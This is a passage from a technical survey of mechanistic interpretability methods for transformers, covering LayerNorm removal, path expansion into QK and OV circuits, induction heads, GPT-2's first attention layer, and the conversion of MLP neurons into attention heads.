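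Most practical uses of this freedom are in compression. *SliceGPT* (2024) rotates the stream so that its coordinates line up with the directions in which activations vary most and least, then deletes the coordinates with the least variation. The rotation is exact, so only the deletion introduces error. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weight matrices easier to compress.

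QuaRot uses rotations to remove outliers, which are a problem for four-bit number formats. If one of 4096 coordinates holds the value 1000 and the others hold zero, a suitable rotation gives every coordinate a value of about 16 or −16. The massive activations that Sun and colleagues found in a few coordinates would likewise be spread across many, although the model would compute the same function.

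A rotation $Q$ does not change the product of a reading matrix and a writing matrix, because $(W_{\text{in}} Q^\top)(Q W_{\text{out}})$ equals $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$.

### Removing normalisation by fine-tuning

Without the division, a normalisation layer could be folded entirely into the weights. Several researchers have removed the division by training the model further, but the resulting model has slightly different outputs, so it is not an exact rewrite of the original.

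Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, observed that the standard deviation of the residual stream varies little between inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens, so he replaced it with a constant in GPT-2 small. Doing this in all layers at once broke the model irreparably, so he did it one layer at a time and trained for a few steps in between. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On The Pile, a more varied dataset, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimated that removing LayerNorm hurts performance as much as shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

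Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that keeps the standard deviation similar across positions. Their losses on OpenWebText after equal fine-tuning were:

| Model | With LayerNorm | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
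| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer training did not close the gap. On The Pile, the average loss of the XL model without LayerNorm was 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. The average was so high because the model was extremely confident and wrong on a very small number of sequences.

The benefit for interpretability shows up in direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's direct contribution to a logit. It divides the component's output by the stored final divisor and multiplies by the unembedding. The true direct effect is the change in the logit when one subtracts that output from the final stream and normalises again. In the "green tea" model, the head adds $(0, 6)$ to a final stream of $(7, 1)$, whose divisor is 5. Attribution gives $(0, 1.2) \cdot (2, 1) = 1.2$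 for the logit of "cup". Without the head, the stream would be $(7, -5)$ and its divisor 6.08, so the logit would fall from 3 to 1.48, a true direct effect of 1.52.

In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues measured an average error across heads equal to 49% of the average size of the true effect. In the model without LayerNorm the error was zero, which follows from the algebra. They expected a similar improvement in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. They found none, which suggests that the method's errors come mainly from the other nonlinearities.

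Findings about these models may not fully carry over to the originals, because the internals changed more than the losses suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream at the first token normally reaches a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. Three neurons in the original model's last MLP regulate its confidence by changing the divisor in the final LayerNorm. Anyone who studied only the model without LayerNorm would miss this mechanism, because removing those neurons from it had no effect on the loss. That model was also overconfident.

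Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, offer an explanation for part of the overconfidence. A final normalisation keeps the length of the last stream vector from affecting the logits. If it is removed, a longer vector scales up all the logits, which lowers the loss whenever the model's top prediction is correct, so training pushes the logits to grow. Kanavalau and colleagues faded out all the normalisation layers together instead of one by one. When they kept the final one, GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.514 on OpenWebText and 2.530 on The Pile, with no blow-up. But the final division is the one that makes direct logit attribution inexact, so this more stable version loses the main benefit that Baroni and colleagues found.

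## Expanding an attention-only transformer into a sum of paths

The product of a matrix that reads from the residual stream and an earlier matrix that writes to it acts like a direct connection between two layers, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Path expansion applies the same idea to whole routes from input tokens to logits, rewriting an attention-only transformer as a sum with one term for each route.

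Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two attention layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and $d_{\text{head}} = 64$, so $d = 768$. The derivation below omits biases and normalisation, as theirs does.

### Two matrices for each head

Substituting the definitions of queries, keys and values into the formulas for an attention head gives

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

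The four weight matrices now appear only in two products:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The first merged matrix, the head's QK circuit, sets where the head attends, and the second, its OV circuit, sets what the head writes when it attends there. Code keeps the four original matrices separate for speed, because each merged matrix has 589,824 entries and the pair it replaces has 98,304 with the sizes above.

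To treat all positions at once, let the columns of a matrix $X$ be the stream vectors at successive positions. The head's output is then $W_{OV} X A^\top$. Multiplying by $W_{OV}$ on the left transforms every position's vector in the same way, and multiplying by $A^\top$ on the right mixes positions. Because the heads of a layer work independently and each adds its own output, the layer turns $X$ into

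$$X + \sum_h W_{OV}^h\, X A^{h\top}$$

### Zero layers and one layer

Let the columns of $T$ be the one-hot token vectors $t_i$, so that the stream starts as $W_E T$. A model with no layers computes the logits

$$Z = W_U W_E\, T$$

Each entry of the matrix $W_U W_E$ is the logit for one token following another in a zero-layer transformer. This model has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best learn how often each token follows each other token (bigram statistics). Every larger transformer contains the same term, known as the direct path, which often represents pairs that no general rule predicts, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

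With one attention layer, the logits are

$$Z = W_U\Big(W_E T + \sum_h W_{OV}^h W_E T A^{h\top}\Big) = W_U W_E\, T + \sum_h \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\, T A^{h\top}$$

At a single position $i$, this says

$$z_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

where $A_{ij}^h$ is the softmax over $j$ of $t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E\big)\, t_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The two matrices in brackets are the expanded OV and QK matrices. Each has one row and one column per vocabulary entry, so every weight now relates one token to another. The rewrite is exact on all inputs as long as one recomputes the attention weights for each input.

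The "green tea" model can serve as an example if we drop its MLP and final normalisation. Its attention weights at "tea" are 0.75 for "green" and 0.25 for "tea", and the paths contribute as follows:

| Path | "cup" | "leaf" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from "tea" | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| "green" through the head | 0.75 × 12 = 9 | 0.75 × −24 = −18 | 0.75 × 24 = 18 |
| "tea" through the head | 0.25 × −12 = −3 | 0.25 × 24 = 6 | 0.25 × −24 = −6 |
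| Sum | 9 | −13 | 13 |

Running the model layer by layer gives the same logits, because the stream at "tea" is $(1, 7)$ after the head. "Car" has the highest logit, so the full model cannot predict "cup" without its MLP.

Normalisation complicates the expansion only slightly in a one-layer model. The embedding table can absorb the first normalisation, and the final one divides all the terms at a position by the same number, so their relative sizes stay the same.

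Positional information also fits into the expansion if it affects only queries and keys, as in the models of Elhage and colleagues and in Llama's rotary method. *RoVE* (2026) notes that with the rotary method, attention scores depend on position only through the distance between two tokens, while each head keeps a single OV matrix. *RoVE* also proposes rotating the values, which makes the expansion need a different OV matrix for every distance.

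Because the split is exact, it can also support proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) divides one-layer, one-head models into the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path, and separates the parts that depend on tokens from those that depend on position. It then uses this decomposition to prove bounds on the models' accuracy.

### Reading skip-trigrams

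A large entry in the expanded QK matrix means that one token attends strongly to another. A large entry in the expanded OV matrix means that attending to a token raises the logit of some next token. Together, these entries link an earlier source token, the current token and the next token, a triple that Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. In "keep … in mind", for example, a head at "in" attends back to "keep" and makes "mind" more likely.

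One can list skip-trigrams without running the model by searching the two matrices for large entries. Many involve copying, in which a token raises its own logit at places where it could plausibly come next. Some deal with quirks of the tokenizer. The name "Ralph" is one token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph the tokenizer splits it into "R" and "alph". Some heads at "R" attend back to the whole name and raise the logit of "alph". Other entries make sense only with background knowledge, such as "Israel … K" raising the logit of "nes", which is explained by the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

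The expansion also explains some mistakes. A head's attention depends on the source and the current token, while its effect on the logits depends on the source and the next token. For a source $a$, current token $b$ and next token $c$, the contribution therefore has roughly the form

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such bugs in their models' weights. They did not measure how much the bugs reduced prediction accuracy, and other heads or the direct path may partly cancel them.

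The expansion is exact, but the skip-trigrams in it are not independent, because attention weights add up to 1 and a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others. This lets a one-layer model compute things that no sum of independent skip-trigrams can. Suppose the text names a colour and a shape, and the next word should be "yes" for a red square or a blue circle and "no" for a red circle or a blue square. Let $r$, $b$, $s$ and $c$ be the fixed amounts that "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" add to the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The task requires $r + s > 0$ and $b + c > 0$, but also $r + c < 0$ and $b + s < 0$. The first two conditions make $r + b + s + c$ positive and the last two make it negative, so no solution exists.

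Two attention heads can together produce "yes" for a red square or a blue circle, and "no" for a red circle or a blue square. The first head attends almost entirely to "blue" if that word is present, and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the shape and writes "yes" for a square and "no" for a circle. The second head does the same with "red" in place of "blue" and the answers reversed. Someone who looked only at the first head's large entry linking "square" to "yes" would miss that the head attends to "blue" instead when both words are present. Predicting what a head does therefore requires comparing its attention scores for all the tokens that could appear together.

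### Testing for copying

The expanded matrices are too large to inspect entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the expanded OV matrix $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ to test whether a head copies. If $Mv = \lambda v$ with a positive $\lambda$, then $v$ describes a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. Most eigenvalues should be positive in a copying head, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying to a significant degree.

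Computing the nonzero eigenvalues of the 50,000 × 50,000 matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ takes little compute. Because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, one can use $W_V W_E W_U W_O$ instead, which is only 64 × 64.

Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying, but they do not prove that every token raises its own logit. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

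has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its first token lowers its own logit by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so they guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues also checked the diagonal entries directly and read through the largest entries of the matrices, and both checks agreed with the eigenvalue test.

### Two layers

A second layer reads the output of the first as well as the token embeddings. Let $g$ number the heads in the first layer and $h$ those in the second. Multiplying out both layers gives

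$$Z = W_U W_E T + \sum_{k} W_U W_{OV}^k W_E\, T A^{k\top} + \sum_{g,\,h} W_U W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g W_E\, T (A^h A^g)^\top$$

where $k$ runs over the heads of both layers. With 12 heads per layer, the sum has one direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 paths through two heads. Each of the 144 pairs works like one extra head, with attention pattern $A^h A^g$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g$. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs virtual attention heads. Two heads that each attend to the previous token, for example, combine into one that attends two tokens back.

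This formula does not show how the second layer chooses where to attend. Its attention scores depend on the stream after the first layer, and expanding that stream on both sides of $W_{QK}$ gives

$$\Big(e_i + \sum_g a_i^g\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}^h \Big(e_j + \sum_g a_j^g\Big)$$

where $e_i = W_E t_i$ is the token's embedding. So each second-layer head's score is itself a sum of 169 terms. An earlier head can influence a later one in three ways:

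| Type of composition | Virtual weights | What the earlier head changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query composition | $W_{QK}^{h\top} W_{OV}^g$ | The later head's queries |
| Key composition | $W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g$ | The later head's keys |
| Value composition | $W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g$ | The vectors that the later head moves |

Query and key composition change the attention pattern, while value composition creates the virtual heads.

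### How an induction head works

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, composition mainly served to build induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text contains "green tea" and later "green" again, the head predicts "tea". It needs two layers:

1. At "tea", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes information about "green" into the stream.
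2. At the second "green", the induction head forms a query from the current token. The key at "tea" contains the information about "green" from the first step, so query and key match and the head attends to "tea".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies, so it raises the logit of "tea".

The match in the second step is a case of key composition. If the first-layer head attends only to the previous token, the relevant term in the attention score is

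$$t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g W_E\big)\, t_{j-1}$$

The score is high when tokens $i$ and $j-1$ are the same, provided the matrix in brackets has large diagonal entries. Without the first-layer head, the score between the second "green" and "tea" could not depend on whether "tea" came after a "green".

Elhage and colleagues tested this account in two ways. First, they ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary statistics about which words go together could not help. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Second, they computed eigenvalues for the matching matrix above and for the expanded OV matrix. Both had strongly positive eigenvalues in all the induction heads. The second test isn't circular, because they had picked out these heads by the size of the key composition,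 which does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues.

Other experiments suggest that depth matters. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Models with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads to estimate these dependencies from the sequence, but single-layer models did not.

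One part of the original analysis was wrong. To measure key composition, Elhage and colleagues used the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^h \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^g \rVert_F}$$

minus its expected value for random matrices. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They used similar ratios for queries and values. Their figure showed significant key composition with a single first-layer head and no other composition. They later published a correction, because their software had reordered the matrices before taking the norm. Reordering is safe for nonzero eigenvalues but not for norms. For example, if

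$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

then $AB$ has norm 1 and $BA$ is zero.

The corrected figure still shows the key composition with the previous-token head, but also more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The three steps above are therefore the simplest way to build an induction head, and the heads in this model do more. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that induction heads in other models can match more than one preceding token.

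### How much the longer paths matter

Virtual heads might be individually weak but important together. Removing them is awkward because a path is not a separate activation that one can set to zero. Elhage and colleagues solved this by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream instead. Only the direct path now reaches the logits.
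3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The logits now include all paths through at most one head.
4. Repeat. Each further run allows paths through one more head.

The change in loss from one run to the next measures how much the newly included paths help. A small example shows why the procedure works. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1, and each of two layers adds twice what it reads. A normal run ends at 9. The second run ends at 1 and saves an output of 2 for each layer. The third run ends at $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$ and saves outputs of 2 and 6. The fourth ends at $1 + 2 + 6 = 9$.

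In the two-layer model, the virtual heads had little effect on the loss. Most of the reduction in loss came from the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer. Since every run reuses the true attention patterns, this result concerns only value composition. Induction heads depend on key composition, whose effects are already included in the saved patterns. Elhage and colleagues also thought that virtual heads might matter more in larger models, which have far more of them.

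Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had derived the same sum of paths earlier for a different purpose. They proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, attention layers without MLPs or a residual stream quickly make the vectors at all positions identical as depth grows. The residual stream prevents this because it lets paths skip layers. If a model has $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the number of paths through exactly $\ell$ heads is

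$$\binom{L}{\ell} H^\ell, \qquad \text{which adds up to } (1 + H)^L$$

With 12 layers of 12 heads, this gives $13^{12}$ paths, or about $2 \times 10^{13}$. Only 9,649 of them pass through two heads or fewer. The count assumes that the attention patterns are held fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. Explaining the patterns themselves requires further expansions like the one for the second layer above.

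Dong and colleagues also tested how useful paths of different lengths are. They trained small six-layer models on three tasks, then computed predictions from random samples of paths of the same length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 for memorising random labels, 0.6 for sorting letters and 0.65 for finding which points lie on the edge of a cloud. Long paths did little better than guessing. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' result, but it is weaker evidence about what a model uses, because a long path that only makes a small correction to the others would look useless on its own.

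### The size of the tables

Even the one-layer form is very large. Each head has an expanded QK matrix and an expanded OV matrix with 2.5 billion entries each, so 12 heads have 60 billion entries, all computed from a model with about 80 million weights. Each matrix has rank at most 64, so its entries are far from independent, and singular vectors can summarise some of that structure.

Because of this size, Elhage and colleagues concluded that whether they "fully understood" their one-layer models depends on what the phrase means. Individual entries can also be misleading. A head may have a weight of zero for a pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair. Attention scores for different current tokens are not directly comparable, because each token has its own softmax.

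### GPT-2's first attention layer

In a full transformer, the first attention layer comes before any MLP, so its attention scores have an exact expansion in terms of tokens and positions. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) worked out this expansion for the smallest GPT-2 in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* to explain detokenization, the process by which early layers put together words and names that the tokenizer has split.

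GPT-2 adds a learned position vector $p_i$ to each token embedding $e_i$. After the usual folds, the only part of LayerNorm that remains is division by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of $e_i + p_i$. The score before scaling and softmax is then a sum of six terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

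Here $b = W_K^\top b_Q$ comes from the query bias.

The first term shows how strongly tokens attend to each other, regardless of position. Kamoda and colleagues ranked all 50,257 vocabulary entries by this term for the current token "iens". In head 7, the top two were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". In the same head, "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" ranked high for "Jackson". In head 4, the top entry for "tarian" was "Liber".

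A further test measured how well each head's ranking picked out the tokens that often come directly before the current one in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88. Four of the 12 heads scored below 0.5, including head 1, which mainly attends to copies of the current token.

The position terms favour nearby tokens. One of them, $b^\top p_j / \sigma_j$, rises steadily with $j$, and another, $p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j / (\sigma_i \sigma_j)$, oscillates but is also high near the current position. The first position is an exception because its position vector has an unusually large variance. Its score would otherwise be strongly negative, but dividing by a large $\sigma_j$ brings it close to zero, which can make it higher than the other scores. The division therefore visibly affects where the model attends.

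The six-term formula is exact for this layer on all inputs, but interpreting it required approximations. The divisor depends on both the token and its position, so the position terms also vary with the tokens. To plot these terms, Kamoda and colleagues averaged over the vocabulary. They also studied the terms separately, although the softmax acts on their sum. The position terms alone predicted the average attention pattern on real text fairly well for head 7, but not for head 1, because that head's strong preference for identical tokens outweighs them.

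The analysis explains why the model attends to nearby, related tokens during detokenization, but not how it avoids joining tokens that are already complete words. It also relies on features that many newer models lack. Llama, for instance, has no position vectors in the residual stream, and the last two terms disappear in models without query biases.

### Where MLPs stop the expansion

A standard transformer has about $4d^2$ weights in each attention layer and $8d^2$ in each MLP, so MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in its layers. Elhage and colleagues expected to understand less than the remaining third with their method, because many attention heads interact with MLPs.

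Path expansion still works up to the input of the first MLP. In a one-layer model, the values that enter the activation function are

$$W_{\text{in}} W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, W_{\text{in}} W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

Expanding the input side of an MLP layer into paths shows how much each token raises or lowers each neuron's input, either directly or through an attention head. On the output side, $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ gives each neuron's direct effect on the logits. The activation function between the two sides prevents us from combining them into complete paths from tokens to logits. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1$, so we can't split a neuron's output into separate contributions from two paths.

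One response is to keep each MLP whole and expand only the linear parts around it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for a small two-layer model. It treats the MLPs and the parts of the attention layers as nodes in a graph with 23 connections, few enough to study one by one. However, the graph doesn't describe what happens inside an MLP.

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also splits the nonlinear layers. It replaces each one with a weighted sum of polynomials, one for each incoming path, plus a remainder equal to the difference between the original layer and that sum. The remainder makes the total exact, but it does not generally vanish as the degree of the polynomials increases. The readable part, the weighted sum, is therefore an approximation, and one has to measure how good it is.

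Chen and colleagues used the shortest paths to read bigrams and skip-trigrams from the weights of OLMo-7B, an open language model. They identified a head in its first layer that seemed to handle mathematical text and three that completed dates or stock phrases. Removing the mathematics head lowered the logit of its example by 0.157. Removing any of the other three changed the logit of its example by less than 0.01, which gives little support for the roles assigned to them.

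Chen and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which further training had made less toxic. The score on a toxicity benchmark fell from 21.25 to 0, while the total probability of toxic word pairs in the bigram paths fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. They concluded that the chat model retains toxic knowledge. This is true of its bigram paths, but those paths skip every attention layer, so the comparison cannot measure how much the training changed the rest of the model.

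## Rewriting MLP neurons as attention heads

If MLP neurons were attention heads, path expansion would not have to stop at the first MLP. Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that attention heads can implement MLP neurons with certain activation functions. The new heads' weights come directly from the trained weights, so the conversion needs no further training.

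### One neuron as one head

The construction adds one extra token, the bias token, to the text. Suppose a head may attend only to its own token, with a score of 0, and to the bias token, with a score of $-x$. The softmax gives its own token the weight

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-x}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} = \sigma(x)$$

If the value at its own token is $x$ and the value at the bias token is 0, the head outputs

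$$\sigma(x) \cdot x + (1 - \sigma(x)) \cdot 0 = \mathrm{SiLU}(x)$$

For $x = 2$, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is $0.881 \times 2 = 1.762$. The bias token is necessary because attention weights add up to 1, so a head that could attend only to its own token would always give it a weight of 1 and would therefore be linear.

To produce these scores and values, every vector gets one more coordinate, which is 0 at ordinary tokens and 1 at the bias token. The bias token's other coordinates are all 0. Let $w$ be the neuron's input weights and $u$ its output direction, so that $x = w \cdot n$. The head's merged matrices are

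$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -w \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} u w^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score for attending to a token is $-x$ times that token's last coordinate, which gives 0 for an ordinary token and $-x$ for the bias token. $W_{OV}$ maps the head's own token to $x u$ and the bias token to zero. The head therefore adds $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)\, u$ to the residual stream, as the neuron did. $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ both have rank 1, so the head needs only $d_{\text{head}} = 1$.

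The last ingredient is a mask, a table of which positions each position may attend to. If the bias token comes first, the mask for "green tea" is

| | Bias token | "green" | "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias token attends to | yes | no | no |
| "green" attends to | yes | yes | no |
| "tea" attends to | yes | no | yes |

In the toy model with SiLU in place of ReLU, the first neuron at "tea" has $n = (0.2, 1.4)$, $w = (1, 2)$ and $u = (2, -2)$, so $x = 3$. The head gives "tea" a weight of 0.953, and $W_{OV}$ turns the vector at "tea" into $(6, -6, 0)$. Their product is $(5.72, -5.72, 0)$, which matches the neuron's activation of 2.86 multiplied by $u$.

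### From one neuron to the whole transformer

Neurons and heads both add their outputs to the stream, so an attention layer with one such head per neuron computes the same output as the MLP. The bias token attends only to itself and receives zero, so it remains unchanged for the next layer.

Huben and Morris extended this to a whole transformer by replacing every MLP in the same way. The original heads keep their weights, padded with zeros for the new coordinate, but their masks must exclude the bias token, which would otherwise take attention from the real tokens even with a score of 0. In the toy model, including the bias token would lower the original head's weights for "green" and "tea" from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.52 and 0.17.

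### Which activation functions it covers

The equality is exact for SiLU. Multiplying the score by a constant $k$ makes the head compute $x\,\sigma(kx)$, which comes close to two other common functions:

| Activation function | Score for the bias token | Largest error per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | $-x$ | 0 |
| GELU | $-1.702\,x$ | 0.0203 |
| ReLU | $-kx$ | $0.2785/k$ |

With $k = 10$, for example, a ReLU neuron's output is off by at most 0.028. A larger $k$ shrinks this error but never removes it. These limits apply to single neurons. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 of them in each layer, so we can't infer from these limits how far the final logits would move.

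The theorem does not cover gated layers such as SwiGLU, whose neurons compute $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,p$ from two different linear functions $g$ and $p$ of the input. A head can take its score from $g$ and its value from $p$, but then it computes $\sigma(g)\,p$, which lacks a factor of $g$. The attention weights cannot supply that factor. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* that a head's weighted sum always lies in the convex hull of its values, which here means between 0 and $p$. If $g = -1$ and $p = 2$, the SwiGLU neuron outputs −0.54, outside that range. Reversing the sign of the value would allow a negative output here but give the wrong sign whenever $g$ is positive.

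Because normalisation keeps $g$ within a bounded range, several heads per neuron, with differently scaled and shifted scores, could approximate $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,p$ closely, though not exactly. The exact theorem therefore covers only MLPs with plain SiLU, not the GELU layers of GPT-2 and GPT-3 or the SwiGLU layers of most current models.

### Normalisation and masks

The proof for whole transformers also assumes, without stating it, that normalisation excludes the extra coordinate. Ordinary LayerNorm would include it in the mean and variance. For example, LayerNorm turns the stream vector $(1, 7)$ into $(-1, 1)$, so a neuron with input weights $(1, 2)$ computes 1. If LayerNorm is applied to the enlarged vector $(1, 7, 0)$, the result is $(-0.54, 1.40, -0.86)$ and the neuron computes 2.26. The last coordinate is also no longer 0, so the token's score for attending to itself is wrong.

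Folding can fix this. RMSNorm keeps a zero at zero and turns $(1, 7, 0)$ into $(0.245, 1.715, 0)$, which is the correct vector $(0.2, 1.4)$ multiplied by $\sqrt{3/2}$. In general the factor is $\sqrt{(d+1)/d}$, and the bias token's 1 becomes $\sqrt{d+1}$. Both are constants (apart from the tiny number that prevents division by zero), so the next weights can absorb them. A LayerNorm model would first have to be converted to RMSNorm with the folds described earlier.

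The special masks also depart from standard transformers, which have only the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Huben and Morris proved that a head can approximate a stricter mask if the stream also records each token's position. The head's weights then separate the scores of permitted and forbidden positions by a large constant $\Omega$. Attention to forbidden positions shrinks exponentially as $\Omega$ grows but reaches zero only in the limit.

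For GPT-2, Huben and Morris calculated an $\Omega$ of about $1.6 \times 10^9$. This is a rough worst-case figure, and the calculation uses 8 for a quantity that they bound at 64. In Huben's tests of an earlier version on small random matrices, an $\Omega$ of 1,000 was enough to keep errors below $10^{-10}$. Adding a very large $\Omega$ to the permitted scores can cause rounding errors. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near $1.6 \times 10^9$ are 128 apart, so most values of $x$ would be lost. Subtracting $\Omega$ from the forbidden scores avoids this.

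### Cost

Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 attention heads and 49,152 neurons, so the conversion adds 49,152 heads per layer, or about 4.7 million in total. Standard code would compute attention over the whole text for each added head. Faster code could skip the masked positions, but it would then do little more than evaluate the original neurons.

Huben's improvements to the construction left the number of heads unchanged but reduced its other requirements. The first version used separate attention layers for the MLP's input weights, activation function and output weights, and extra coordinates to store the neurons' values in between. The next version combined these steps, because a single head already reads from the stream linearly, applies a nonlinear function and writes back linearly. The paper then replaced the position coordinates with explicit masks. In the table, $N$ is the maximum length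 of the text, which is 2,048 tokens for GPT-3.

| Version | Attention layers per MLP | Width of the stream | Width for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 3 | $5d + N + 1$ | 63,489 |
| Second version | 1 | $d + N + 1$ | 14,337 |
| Paper, with explicit masks | 1 | $d + 1$ | 12,289 |

### What a reader gains

Huben and Morris hoped that methods for attention-only models would work on MLPs too. Formally, they do, since one can draw the attention pattern of a neuron's head or test it for copying with the eigenvalues of its expanded OV matrix. But the pattern contains only $\sigma(x)$ and $1 - \sigma(x)$ at each position, which is the neuron's activation in another form. The expanded OV matrix has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, $w^\top W_E W_U u$, which is positive if the neuron tends to raise the logits of the same tokens that activate it. One can compute this eigenvalue from the neuron's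 weights without rewriting the neuron as an attention head.

Path expansion also works, because the neuron's output is now an attention weight times a linear function of the residual stream. In the toy example, the two coordinates of the input contribute 0.2 and 2.8 to $x = 3$. Multiplying each by the weight 0.953 splits the output of 2.86 into 0.19 and 2.67. However, the weight depends on the whole input, so the split is valid only while the weight is held fixed. As with ordinary heads, the expansion does not explain the attention weight's value, which is most of what we want to know about a neuron.

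The conversion has an advantage over many other exact rewrites because each new head corresponds to one neuron in the original network. The converted network's intermediate steps are therefore faithful to the original's, but they are no easier to interpret. For example, a neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text becomes a head that attends to the current token in both cases.

No one appears to have published work that uses this conversion to interpret a trained model. A later paper, *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025), also converts MLPs to attention, but to compare which functions the two architectures can represent. Its attention heads compute only the linear maps, and the activation functions remain separate steps.

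### Are MLPs hard to read because they have so many heads?

In GPT-3, MLPs have about twice as many weights as attention layers, but after the conversion they have 512 times as many heads. Huben tentatively concluded that researchers may have found MLPs harder to understand simply because there is so much more to study. If so, a method that works on attention-only models with 10,000 heads should also work on models with 20 ordinary heads and MLPs.

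One problem with this idea is that the ratio depends on what counts as a head. A GPT-3 head has $d_{\text{head}} = 128$ and can be split exactly into 128 heads with the same attention pattern and rank-1 OV matrices. The 96 ordinary heads then become 12,288, and the ratio drops from 512 to 4. The heads that replace neurons are also simpler in that they never move information between tokens.

Elhage and colleagues instead thought the obstacle was that the clearest way forward on MLPs required individually interpretable neurons, and they had found few. Later work fits this explanation better. Transcoders usually have many more units than the MLPs they approximate, yet people find their units easier to label, so a large number of units can't be the whole problem.

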